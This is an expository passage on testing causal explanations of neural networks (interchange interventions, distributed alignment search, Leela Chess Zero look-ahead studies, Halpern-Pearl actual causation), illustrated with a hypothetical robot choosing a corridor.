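| All four combinations of P and H equally often | 87.5% |
| Only bases with P = 0 and sources with P = 1 and H = 1 | 0% |

An engineer who ran fifty swaps using naturally occurring scenes would have more than a 25% chance of seeing no failure. Swaps of S would never reveal the mistake, because both wirings give the same action after every such swap.

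### Variables spread over many neurons

So far the engineer has known which neurons to swap. Real networks rarely make this easy, because one neuron can contribute to several concepts and one concept can involve many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1:

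- first neuron = 0.94 × first input − 0.34 × second input
- second neuron = 0.34 × first input + 0.94 × second input
- output = true if the two neurons add up to more than 1.8

The network gets all four cases right. A natural account is that it stores each input separately and then combines them. One test aligns the first input with the first neuron and replaces that neuron's value in the base, (0, 1), with its value in the source, (1, 1). According to the account, this swap makes both inputs 1, so the output should be true. But the first neuron is 0.60 in the source and the second is 0.94 in the base. They add up to 1.54, and the output is false.

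The account is correct, but the alignment is wrong because the two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the activations back gives two coordinates that equal the inputs. If the engineer swaps the first coordinate and then rotates forward again, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the output is true.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for such rotations automatically. The researcher picks a layer and the number of rotated coordinates that should carry each variable. The high-level model supplies the correct output for many swaps. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts the rotation until swapping those coordinates produces these outputs as often as possible. The network and the high-level model stay fixed. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns the number of coordinates. Searching many layers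 one at a time is still slow, so *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) first compares the effects of swaps at many sites to find promising ones. On a multiple-choice task with the language model Gemma-2-2B, this made the search about twenty times faster with similar accuracy.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested DAS on a network that received two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs were both equal or both unequal. They compared three accounts, all of which give the right answer on every input. In the first, the network works out whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. In the second, it works this out in advance only for the left pair. In the third, it stores the first object and does all the computation at the end. In the first layer, the best scores were 100, 99 and 52 per cent respectively, where chance is about 50. A search over groups of whole neurons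 reached only 60 per cent for the first account. The researchers could therefore use DAS to reject the third account, even though it fits the behaviour perfectly. The first two accounts can both score highly because a network that computes both equalities also computes the left one.

The researchers computed these scores on the same swaps they used to fit the rotation, so the scores may be somewhat too high. They also ran DAS on untrained networks, which perform at chance on the task. DAS could not raise the score in small networks, but it could in networks with hidden layers far larger than the input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues conclude that DAS cannot build wholly new behaviour out of random structure. However, the result also shows that in a large enough network, the search can find structure that raises the score even when the network has learned nothing.

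Coordinates can also get a perfect score for a variable when they hold only the inputs needed to compute it. In a second experiment, the team studied BERT, a language model, on the task of judging whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". DAS found coordinates that behaved exactly like a yes-or-no variable for this relation. But a second rotation split them almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word. The network had stored the two words separately and had not yet computed the relation. Similarly, coordinates that seem to represent "the left corridor is blocked" could hold only the warning sign and its position. The equality network passed this check, since its representation of "equal" did not split into the objects.

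### A free enough map fits any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, which are a simple kind of map. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and there is evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The assumptions are:

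- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, each output is reachable from some set of activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to line up with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, if a layer contains the whole input, a complicated enough map can itself calculate the value the algorithm's variable would have and write it into a reserved coordinate. After a swap, the map can turn the new combination into activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm would give. In the fork agent example, a robot with the parallel wiring holds both P and H in its activations, so a free map could calculate "H and not P", label it K, and give the mistaken priority account a perfect score.

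The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible networks to serve as maps and tried them on Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. With these maps, it reached 100 per cent accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. On the earlier equality task, the variables were much easier to find in the first layer than in the third when the maps were rotations, but this difference disappeared with the more powerful maps.

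An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. As the largest Pythia model in the study learned the task, the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 per cent from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps on this basis. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, so it may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to think the network stores the relevant variables linearly.

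Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map's accuracy was low. A similar test for the robot would fit the map on some corridors and test it on others that look different, because new photographs of the same corridors would be too easy a test. It would also help to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the account scores just as well there, the score is not evidence of what the robot has learned.

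*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three further precautions, none of which gives complete protection. The map should assign a separate group of low-level variables to each high-level variable. The test should penalise maps that omit a causal influence. Some interventions should change several variables at once, because changing one at a time can miss how they interact.

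### Where an account agrees with the network

Even with a simple map, an account can score well without describing the network's computation. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to evaluate the formula "(a and b) or c", where each letter stands for a simple comparison that is true half the time. Using DAS, they found a site partway through the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with about 78 per cent accuracy. This is well above chance, but the site could hold either a noisy version of the answer or a clean version of something else.

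Li and colleagues looked at which pairs of inputs could exchange activations in both directions without a mismatch, and searched for large sets of inputs in which nearly every pair could. In the largest set, "a and b" was almost always false. On those inputs the whole formula reduces to c, so a site that carries only c looks like one that carries the answer. Such a site would score 81 per cent, close to the figure DAS found, which supports the reading that the site DAS found carries only c. They then added "a and b" to the account as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the structure of the whole formula.

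An engineer could make the same mistake with the fork agent. In the 90 per cent of scenes where the habit is absent, the robot turns right exactly when P = 1. If the engineer mistook neurons that carry only P for neurons that carry the robot's final decision, that account would still score 91 per cent on naturally occurring scenes, under either wiring. The 9 per cent of failures would all involve pairs in which the habit is present in one scene and absent in the other. The engineer could sort the failures this way to see which variable is missing.

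### How many swaps are enough

A score from a few hundred swaps is an estimate, and it needs error bounds like any other. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, a standard bound says that the estimate will be within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that:

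- n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95 per cent confidence, 738 swaps are enough to be within five percentage points, and about 18,400 to be within one.

This bound doesn't hold if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. One version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the true average. If a value were correct, the bets would be unlikely ever to win much, so a large enough win rules that value out. In Asiaee's experiments, this version needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps than a simpler one. A researcher can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, as long as the calculation gives those swaps less weight to compensate.

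Asiaee applied the method to simplified versions of a network that reads handwritten digits. Each version kept some of the 512 units in one layer. In every test, each retained unit had a fixed chance of taking its value from another image. The table gives the estimated accuracy of four versions under mild and severe swapping:

| Simplified version | Each unit swapped with probability 0.1 | Each unit swapped with probability 0.5 |
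|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 256 most variable units | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Keeps 256 units and approximates the rest from them | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeps 256 units chosen at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |
| Keeps 64 units and approximates the rest from them | 92.9% | 46.2% |

Under mild swapping, Asiaee could certify that all four were at least 90 per cent accurate, and the first needed only 64 tests. Under severe swapping, none came close. The random selection is the most informative case because it shows that a version that discards half the units arbitrarily can still be certified if the test is mild enough. Asiaee says the method addresses only the error from limited sampling. It can't establish that an account captures the causal structure of interest.

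A good score therefore supports a claim only about the inputs and interventions tested. Chang and colleagues write that high accuracy supports a match on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction. For the robot, the engineer could defensibly claim that the priority account gives the right action at least 95 per cent of the time when K is swapped between naturally occurring scenes. That would also be true of a robot with the parallel wiring, where the figure is 97.5 per cent. To support the claim that the planner silences the habit, the engineer has to report separately on the swaps where the two wirings give different actions, which are those whose source scenes resemble the episode under investigation. Only one in forty swaps between naturally occurring scenes is of this kind.

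## Why a good general account can be wrong about one decision

A simple high-level model of the fork agent leaves out the habit and uses the single equation A = P, which means that the robot turns right exactly when it predicts that the left corridor is blocked.

To test the account on a robot with the parallel wiring, the engineer swaps P between naturally occurring scenes. After each swap, the robot has the source's prediction and the base's habit:

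- The account gives A = P in the source.
- The robot gives A = (P in the source) or (H in the base).

The two differ only when P = 0 in the source and H = 1 in the base. P is 0 in half the scenes and H is 1 in a tenth, so they differ in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 per cent of swaps, and the account's interchange intervention accuracy is 95 per cent.

In the episode that needs explaining, however, H was 1. The account implies that without the prediction the robot would not have turned right. This is false, because the habit alone would have produced the turn. Running more swaps would not reveal a problem with the score, since 95 per cent is the account's true accuracy. The score is an average over all pairs of scenes, and the episode belongs to a group in which the account does much worse:

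| Swaps of P | Accuracy of A = P |
|---|---|
| Base and source drawn as scenes naturally occur | 95% |
| Only bases with H = 1 | 50% |
| The episode as base, and only sources with P = 0 | 0% |

The last row contains the swaps that remove the prediction from the episode, which are the ones that matter for explaining it.

The account would still be a sensible guide for someone who knew only that the robot had predicted a blocked corridor and turned right. The habit favours right in one in ten such scenes, so it is true nine times out of ten that the robot would not have turned right without the prediction. Once the engineer learns that H was 1, the nine-in-ten figure no longer applies.

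Averages of patching effects hide the same kind of variation. Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, a web guide to testing claims about networks, gives the example of an attention head whose patching score averages 0.5 over 100 inputs. The head might have a moderate effect on every input, or it might determine the output on half of them and do nothing on the rest. The fork agent resembles the second case, because removing the prediction changes the action in 90 per cent of the scenes that contain it and leaves it unchanged in the rest. Researchers could see the difference by reporting results for each input. Mechanistic Validity lists a planned tool that would do this for actual causes, but it has not been written yet.

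### When look-ahead does not decide the move

The look-ahead experiments on Leela Chess Zero, a chess network, showed that information about a future move affects its choice of current move, but they used puzzles that Leela solves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

The researchers used the logit lens, which shows what a network would choose if it stopped partway through. They switched off the contributions of all layers after a certain point and passed the result to the part of the network that picks a move. To check that these intermediate choices were meaningful, they had the versions cut off at different layers play against each other. Playing strength rose with every layer, from an Elo rating of 351 for the input alone to 2,268 for the full network.

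In many puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the full network played something else. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They used the selection criteria of the earlier look-ahead experiments to collect 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network could follow the winning line after being given the correct first move, meaning that it gave each of its own later moves more than 50 per cent probability.

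One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results:

- Patching the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move.
- A probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.
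- One attention head carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square through a single number. In 61.6 per cent of forgotten puzzles, setting this number to zero had a larger effect than doing the same to the head's other 4,095 numbers together.

The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than in solved puzzles. The researchers attribute this to the network already giving the correct move a low probability, so that the probability could not fall as far.

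So the network looked ahead and found the right move, and later processing overrode it. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the network's first choice just before the last feed-forward layer, the final stage before the part that picks the move. In 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, but the network usually played a quiet move instead. According to measures of king safety and threats from Stockfish, another chess program, the early and middle layers favour attacking moves and the late layers put more weight on safety, which may explain why the network dropped the correct moves.

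They then tried to reverse this shift by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations. They computed the direction from ordinary games to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats. Steering near the end of the network recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved. Random directions helped much less.

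This is good evidence that a preference for safe play causes many of the failures, but weaker evidence that it caused the failure on any single puzzle. Steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, where there was no correct choice to override. Because the puzzles so often require a sacrifice, pushing the network towards attack will produce some right answers even where a preference for safety had not overridden a correct choice. The causal experiments also cover only one Leela network, although forgotten puzzles occur in others. The experiments do not show how the network implements its preference for safety.

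In a forgotten puzzle, the explanation "it moved there because it looked ahead" is false, even though the network did look ahead and the look-ahead had an effect. In one such puzzle, zeroing the single number in the attention head reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Look-ahead had therefore made the winning move more likely, but the network played a different one. An investigator who found look-ahead with a probe, and confirmed by patching that it was active, could easily conclude that look-ahead caused the move the network played, when it had made that move less likely.

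The explanation can also fail when the network plays the right move. In the general set, 57 per cent of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of solved ones. In some solved puzzles, then, a preference for safety may also favour the winning move. These puzzles would resemble the fork episode, where two routes lead to the same action. To explain a particular move, an investigator has to find out which move the look-ahead favoured and whether the network would have played the same move without it.

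General claims about the final layer have the same limitation. This layer raises the network's Elo rating from 1,670 to 2,268, so it improves Leela's play overall, but in the forgotten puzzles it often makes the play worse. The training objective doesn't explain these failures, because Leela learns to imitate the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its weight on the correct move. They suggest that the network learned a preference that works well in the positions it trained on, and also applies it in rare positions where it works badly.

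In the fork agent, neither wiring lets the habit override a prediction. A robot that worked more like Leela could predict that the left corridor was blocked and turn left anyway.

### Explanations that vary with the input

If one account doesn't fit every input, researchers can use several and state which inputs each one covers. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) developed a method for this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The network held the three numbers separately in its early layers and only their sum by layer 11. In the layers between, accounts such as "it adds the first two numbers and then the third" were partly accurate. They ask whether an account is mostly right or could be completely misleading if it correctly predicts the output for 70 per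 cent of swaps, in which internal values from one input are replaced with those from another.

The method assigns each input to a candidate account. It tests every pair of inputs by swapping activations in both directions. For each account, it looks for a large set of inputs on which the average accuracy stays above a chosen threshold. The account with the largest set gets those inputs, and the process repeats with the rest. Leftover inputs go to a trivial account, which cannot fail because it describes no intermediate steps. The share of inputs that get a non-trivial account measures how much the explanation covers.

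In a second task, the network evaluated 64 logical expressions. When Pîslar and colleagues required perfect accuracy, no single account they compared covered more than half of the expressions, while some pairs of accounts covered 75 or 88 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent accuracy, every account covered every expression, so the test could not distinguish between the accounts.

For the fork agent, A = P is perfectly accurate in the 90 per cent of scenes where the habit is absent, but the episode falls in the other 10 per cent. If the engineer proposes A = H for these scenes, every swap of H within the group succeeds, because H is always 1 and the robot always turns right. But in the priority wiring, the planner silenced the habit in this episode, and K was 0, so A = H would attribute the turn to a signal that never got through. By sorting the scenes correctly, the engineer can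 tell that A = P does not apply to the episode, but not what happened in it.

When an input fits two accounts, the method also assigns it to whichever covers more inputs at that stage. If the threshold is below 100 per cent, the average for a set can hide failures on individual inputs. An engineer should therefore check swaps that involve the episode itself rather than rely on the group it belongs to.

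The opposite mistake is to infer separate mechanisms from explanations that merely look different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, which are small sets of a network's components and connections that reproduce much of its performance on a task. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to produce "D". The task stayed the same across five sets of symbols: four grouped by how common the symbols were in the training data, and a mixed set as a control. They extracted three circuits per set in each of five Pythia language models, 75 in all.

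The circuits for common and rare symbols contained different connections, and those for rare symbols were larger. Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and they call the false appearance of separate mechanisms for copying common and rare symbols "phantom specialization". When they tested each circuit on the other bands, connections found in only one band helped in the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most bands shared were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands also worked, and even repeated extractions from the same band gave different circuits.

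A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests can detect a real difference. A control experiment therefore used small networks trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct tests confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the circuit method detected the difference. In the copying task, the tests could still have missed very small differences between bands, or differences within individual components.

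Suppose an engineer extracts a circuit from the scene of a collision and finds that it differs from the robot's usual circuit. A second extraction from the same scene might differ just as much from the first, so the difference doesn't show that the robot decided in an unusual way. The engineer should run each circuit on the scenes the other was extracted from. There is reason to think that the robot used a different mechanism in the collision scene only if the usual circuit fails there.

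### Experiments on a single run

Some researchers doubt that experiments of this kind can support claims about a single run at all. The argument depends on a distinction by Pearl, often called the ladder of causation, between three kinds of question. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels them seeing, doing and imagining. In the notation below, x is the possible cause and y the outcome:

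- Seeing, p(y | x): how often does the fork agent turn right in scenes where it does not predict a blocked corridor? One time in ten.
- Doing, p(y | do(x)): how often would it turn right if someone removed the prediction from every scene? Also one time in ten.
- Imagining, p(y_x | x′, y′): given that the robot predicted a blocked corridor, the habit favoured right and the robot turned right, would it have turned right without the prediction? Yes.

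The first two answers agree only because P and H are independent. If the habit were more common in scenes with blocked corridors, seeing and doing would give different figures. The third answer differs from the second because it takes into account what else was true in the episode.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evidence about one kind of question does not support claims about a higher kind. Patching experiments usually report the average effect of a change over many prompts, which answers a question about doing. "This component caused this output" is a claim about one run, so it answers a question about imagining. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them. Language models did most of the classification, so the figure is rough.

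Pearl's procedure for answering the third kind of question has three steps. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have said if its fifth layer had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in":

1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the unseen factors behind this run.
2. Action: set the fifth layer to the Colosseum values.
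3. Prediction: work out the result, keeping the unseen factors as they were.

They argue that standard patching performs only the second step, because it has no structural model with which to carry out the other two.

This argument is correct about averages, as the 95 per cent score for A = P shows, but it seems too strong as an objection to patching a single recorded run. Asiaee points out that the network contains no extra randomness, so the input and the intervention together determine all the activations and the output. The input is therefore the only outside factor, and the engineer has a record of it. The weights supply the equations that the third step needs. If the engineer runs the same input again and overwrites the chosen activations, the result is what this network would have computed with those values.

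The aspirin question often used to illustrate the ladder of causation is much harder than a question about a recorded forward pass, meaning one computation from input to output. If a headache goes away after an aspirin, nobody can return to that morning and leave out the pill. Many facts about the person's body are also unknown and have to be inferred, a step called abduction, whereas a recorded forward pass has no missing facts to infer.

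The engineer can load the image from the episode's fork, replace the activations that carry P with those from a scene where P = 0, and let the rest of the network run. The robot still turns right. This single run refutes what A = P implies about the episode. Researchers who publish patching averages have usually done many such runs to compute them, so they could report the individual results as well.

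Joshi and colleagues allow for this reply. They list as an open question the conditions under which patching gives the same answer as a true counterfactual in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The fork agent suggests part of the answer, which is that the two agree when the record of the run is complete and the question is about specific activations, though either condition can fail.

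A complete record may require more than the camera image. Some agents choose actions partly at random, so the engineer has to reuse the same random numbers. Otherwise a different action on the second run might be due to chance. If an agent carries activations from one step to the next, the engineer also has to restore its earlier state. Rerunning the network gives only the agent's next action, so the engineer needs a model of the left corridor to find out whether the robot would have hit something there.

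The engineer also has to decide what "without the prediction" means. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) distinguishes intervening on a neuron from asking what would have happened on an individual input if the neuron's value had been different. For the second, its experiments change the input and run it through the unaltered network, which the paper describes as carrying out Pearl's three steps. For the robot, that could mean removing a warning sign from the image. If the sign is also part of what triggers the habit, both P and H become 0 and the robot no longer turns right. Overwriting only the activations for P leaves the habit in place, and the robot still turns right. Both results are exact, but the claim that the prediction caused the turn is about P, so the engineer should overwrite P alone.

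That choice relies on general evidence, because the engineer knows which activations carry P only from probing and swapping across many scenes. If the alignment is wrong, the rerun will show the effect of changing something other than P. Joshi and colleagues also note that a counterfactual about one run does not support a claim such as "layer 5 encodes location". Explanations of single decisions and general accounts each rely on evidence for the other, but neither implies the other.

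### Building general structure from single cases

One philosophical explanation for this gap treats general causal structure as an abstraction from all the possible single cases that involve the same variables. An arrow goes from one variable to another if some value of the first causes some value of the second in at least one case. Frequencies across cases are then used to separate direct causes from indirect ones. A variable's direct causes are the smallest set of its causes whose values make the others irrelevant to its probability.

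For the fork agent, scenes with only the prediction justify an arrow from P to A, and scenes with only the habit, just 5 per cent of the total, justify one from H to A.

This procedure discards the details of individual cases. Suppose two people throw stones at a vase, and one hit is enough to break it. The first person's stone may arrive first, or the second's, or both may arrive together, and the cause of the break is different in each case. All three cases have the same general structure, with an arrow from each throw to the vase and the equation "the vase breaks if either person throws", so you can't tell from the arrows and the equation alone whose stone broke the vase. Similarly, the parallel and priority wirings have the same structure when the only variables are P, H and A.

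Discarding these details makes general causal knowledge more secure. Philosophers disagree about what makes one event cause another. Some require a physical process that connects the two, such as a stone's flight to the vase, while others require only that the effect would not have happened without the cause. These theories often give different answers about a single case. But an arrow in the general structure needs only one case of causation, and the theories usually agree on at least one, so they mostly lead to the same structure. That structure therefore can't show which theory is right about a case where they disagree.

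A single case reveals little about the general structure either. It can show that an arrow exists, but not how often the cause operates or what else can produce the effect. It also can't show which causes are direct, since identifying them requires frequencies across many cases. Even many cases may not be enough if two variables always change together. In the priority wiring, S always equals P, so no record of the robot's normal behaviour could show whether the prediction acts on the turn directly or only through the planner's signal. To find out, the engineer would have to intervene on S or P.

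One objection is that the general model of the vase is too simple, since it could distinguish the cases if it included the time at which each stone arrives. A defender of the abstraction view can answer that arrival times are details of single cases, which general structure leaves out. This answer is fair for the vase but less convincing for a neural network, because S and K are part of how the fork agent works in every scene. A general model that includes them does distinguish the two wirings.

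A detailed general model is therefore much more useful than A = P for explaining one decision, whatever their scores. The engineer still has to add the values S and K took in the episode and apply a rule for identifying the causes.

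## Testing whether the prediction was an actual cause

Halpern and Pearl's definitions provide such a rule. They extend the but-for test by letting the investigator hold other parts of the episode fixed, which is enough to distinguish the two wirings of the fork agent.

In practice, the test has five steps:

1. Record the episode, including the agent's inputs, any hidden state it carried over from earlier steps, and any random draws it used.
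2. State which event needs explaining, and what would have counted as its not happening.
3. Try the but-for test by changing the suspected cause alone and rerunning the episode.
4. If the event still happens, search for a witness. Change the suspected cause again, but hold some other variables at the values they had in the episode, and see whether the event still happens.
5. Check that no smaller part of the suspected cause would pass the test by itself.

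Whether an obstacle counts as a cause of a crash depends on how the event is described. Elimelech and colleagues show a simulated car that crashes into one obstacle. When they remove a different obstacle from the track, the car still crashes, but somewhere else. The removed obstacle made no difference to whether the car crashed, but it did affect which obstacle the car hit, so they classify crashes by the obstacle hit. Using the car's exact path as the event would be too specific, because the slightest change to any obstacle in view could alter the path. They also rule out obstacles that the car never observed, since these cannot have affected its steering.

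A real robot at a fork could go left, stop or turn back, and the reason it went right rather than left may differ from the reason it went right rather than stopping. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) point out in *Searching for Actual Causes* that the Halpern-Pearl definition does not directly account for such contrasts. An engineer who wants to know why the robot didn't stop should accept only a rerun in which it stops. For the fork agent, the event is A = 1 and the contrast is any outcome in which the robot doesn't turn right.

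If nobody saved the random draws, the engineer can't rerun the episode exactly. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses Fenton-Glynn's probabilistic definition of a cause for stochastic systems. Roughly, a cause must make the effect more probable than it would be in comparable scenarios without the cause. In one example, a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, and after one step it may be moving slowly forward. The chance of failing by way of that state is 34.5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for failing without passing through it, so that state counts as a cause of failure. If the draws were saved, the engineer can use the ordinary definition and find out what made the difference in this run.

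### The three conditions

In the formal definition, X = x is the suspected cause, which can be one event or several together, and φ (phi) is the event to be explained. M is the model and u is the context. The symbol ⊨ means that what follows it is true in that model and context, and square brackets contain interventions.

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The suspected cause and the event both happened.
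- AC2: There is a set of variables W, whose actual values are w, and an alternative value x′ such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] not φ. If X had been different and the variables in W had kept their actual values, the event would not have happened.
- AC3: No smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The variables in W, their values w and the alternative x′ make up the witness. W can be empty, in which case AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is a cause. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

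This version of AC2 belongs to the modified definition, which Halpern published in 2015. The standard case for explaining it is a variant of the story about Suzy and Billy in which both children throw. Suzy's rock reaches a bottle first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. The model has a variable for each throw (ST and BT), one for each rock hitting the intact bottle (SH and BH), and one for the bottle shattering (BS):

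- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Both children throw (ST = 1, BT = 1). Suzy's rock hits (SH = 1) and the bottle shatters (BS = 1), but Billy's rock does not hit (BH = 0). Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because without it Billy's rock would hit and the bottle would still shatter. But Billy's rock does not actually hit, so we can hold BH at 0. If we then set ST to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause.

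Billy's throw has no such witness. If we set BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits, and holding any of the other variables at their actual values doesn't change that. Changing both throws together saves the bottle, but AC3 rules out the pair because Suzy's throw meets the other conditions by itself.

The same method applies to an example from Urbaniak and colleagues, in which Alice applies for a loan from a bank that rejects all women without checking their credit. If we change her gender while holding fixed that nobody checked her score, the bank no longer has either ground for refusing her, so her gender was a cause of the refusal. Improving her score makes no difference, whatever we hold fixed.

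### Two earlier versions of the second condition

Under the original 2001 definition, the investigator could also set other variables to values they did not have in the episode. In Halpern and Pearl's example, two fires advance on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns it down, and fire B would have done so soon afterwards. If nobody had started fire B, the house's fate would have depended on fire A. But removing fire A instead would make it depend on fire B, which did not burn the house, so the definition had to restrict which changes count.

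The original AC2 has two parts. It divides the model's variables into W, which the investigator may set to any values w, and Z, which contains X and the rest:

- AC2(a): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] not φ.
- AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z, where z gives the actual values.

AC2(b) requires that restoring the suspected cause bring the event back, even if we also return any of the variables in Z to their actual values. For Suzy, we can set BT to 0, and the bottle then shatters if and only if she throws. If we try the same for Billy by setting ST to 0, AC2(b) fails because his rock did not actually hit. When we return BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle survives even though he throws.

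Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample in 2003. A prisoner dies if A loads a gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires another gun. A loads, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because the investigator can imagine that B fires and C does not. The updated definition of 2005 therefore strengthens the second part:

- AC2(bᵘ): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

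The event must now occur again even if the investigator makes only some of the imagined changes. If C does not shoot and B does what B actually did, the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

Other counterexamples remained after this change. In one by Brad Weslake, a lamp lights if at least two of three switches are in the same position. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the first matches neither. The updated definition still counts it as a cause, because it would have mattered if the second switch had been at 1. The modified definition avoids this by letting the investigator hold variables only at their actual values. An explanation of why Suzy broke the bottle also relies on what actually happened, namely that her rock hit and Billy's did not.

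AC2(b) then becomes unnecessary. Halpern also proved that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the other two, so a positive result carries over to them but a negative result does not. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) still presents all three versions, so an investigator should say which one a result relies on.

### Verdicts on the two wirings

The priority wiring has the same structure as the rock-throwing model. The prediction corresponds to Suzy's throw, the habit to Billy's, the planner's signal S to her hit, and the habit's signal K to his. The engineer can test it with a few reruns of the recorded episode, in which P, H, S and A were 1 and K was 0:

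| Intervention | A in the priority wiring | A in the parallel wiring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| P set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P set to 0, K held at 0 | 0 | no K in this wiring |
| H set to 0, K held at 0 | 1 | no K in this wiring |
| P and H both set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the priority wiring, the but-for test fails because removing the prediction lets the habit's signal through. The engineer then holds K at 0, its value in the episode, and sets P to 0. Both S and K are now 0, so the robot does not turn right. The prediction was therefore a cause of the turn, and its witness is K held at 0 and P changed to 0.

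The habit was neither a cause nor part of one. The planner's signal was already producing a right turn, and the turn doesn't depend on the habit, whichever other variables are held fixed. Removing the prediction and the habit together stops the turn, but the prediction passes the test on its own, so AC3 excludes the pair.

In the parallel wiring, H is the only other variable the engineer can hold fixed while changing P. H is actually 1, which keeps the robot turning right. Changing only the prediction or only the habit therefore doesn't stop the turn, but changing both does. Under the modified definition, the cause is the pair, P = 1 and H = 1, and each event is only part of it. Under the original and updated definitions, each event is a cause by itself, because the engineer can set the other variable to 0, and the turn then depends on the remaining one.

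In the priority wiring, it is true that the robot turned right because it predicted that the left corridor was blocked, and false that it turned out of habit. In the parallel wiring, the prediction is only one of two contributors. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under the modified definition, so citing the prediction alone is acceptable in conversation. It would mislead in an accident report, because someone could cite the habit alone with equal justification. It would be better to write that the prediction and the habit both contributed to the turn and that either would have been enough.

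Many people would take the sentence to imply that the robot would have done something else if it hadn't made the prediction. On that reading, the sentence is false for both wirings, because the robot would still have turned right. An engineer who concluded that the prediction was the cause, and corrected the world model to prevent another such turn, would find that the robot still turned right in the same scene.

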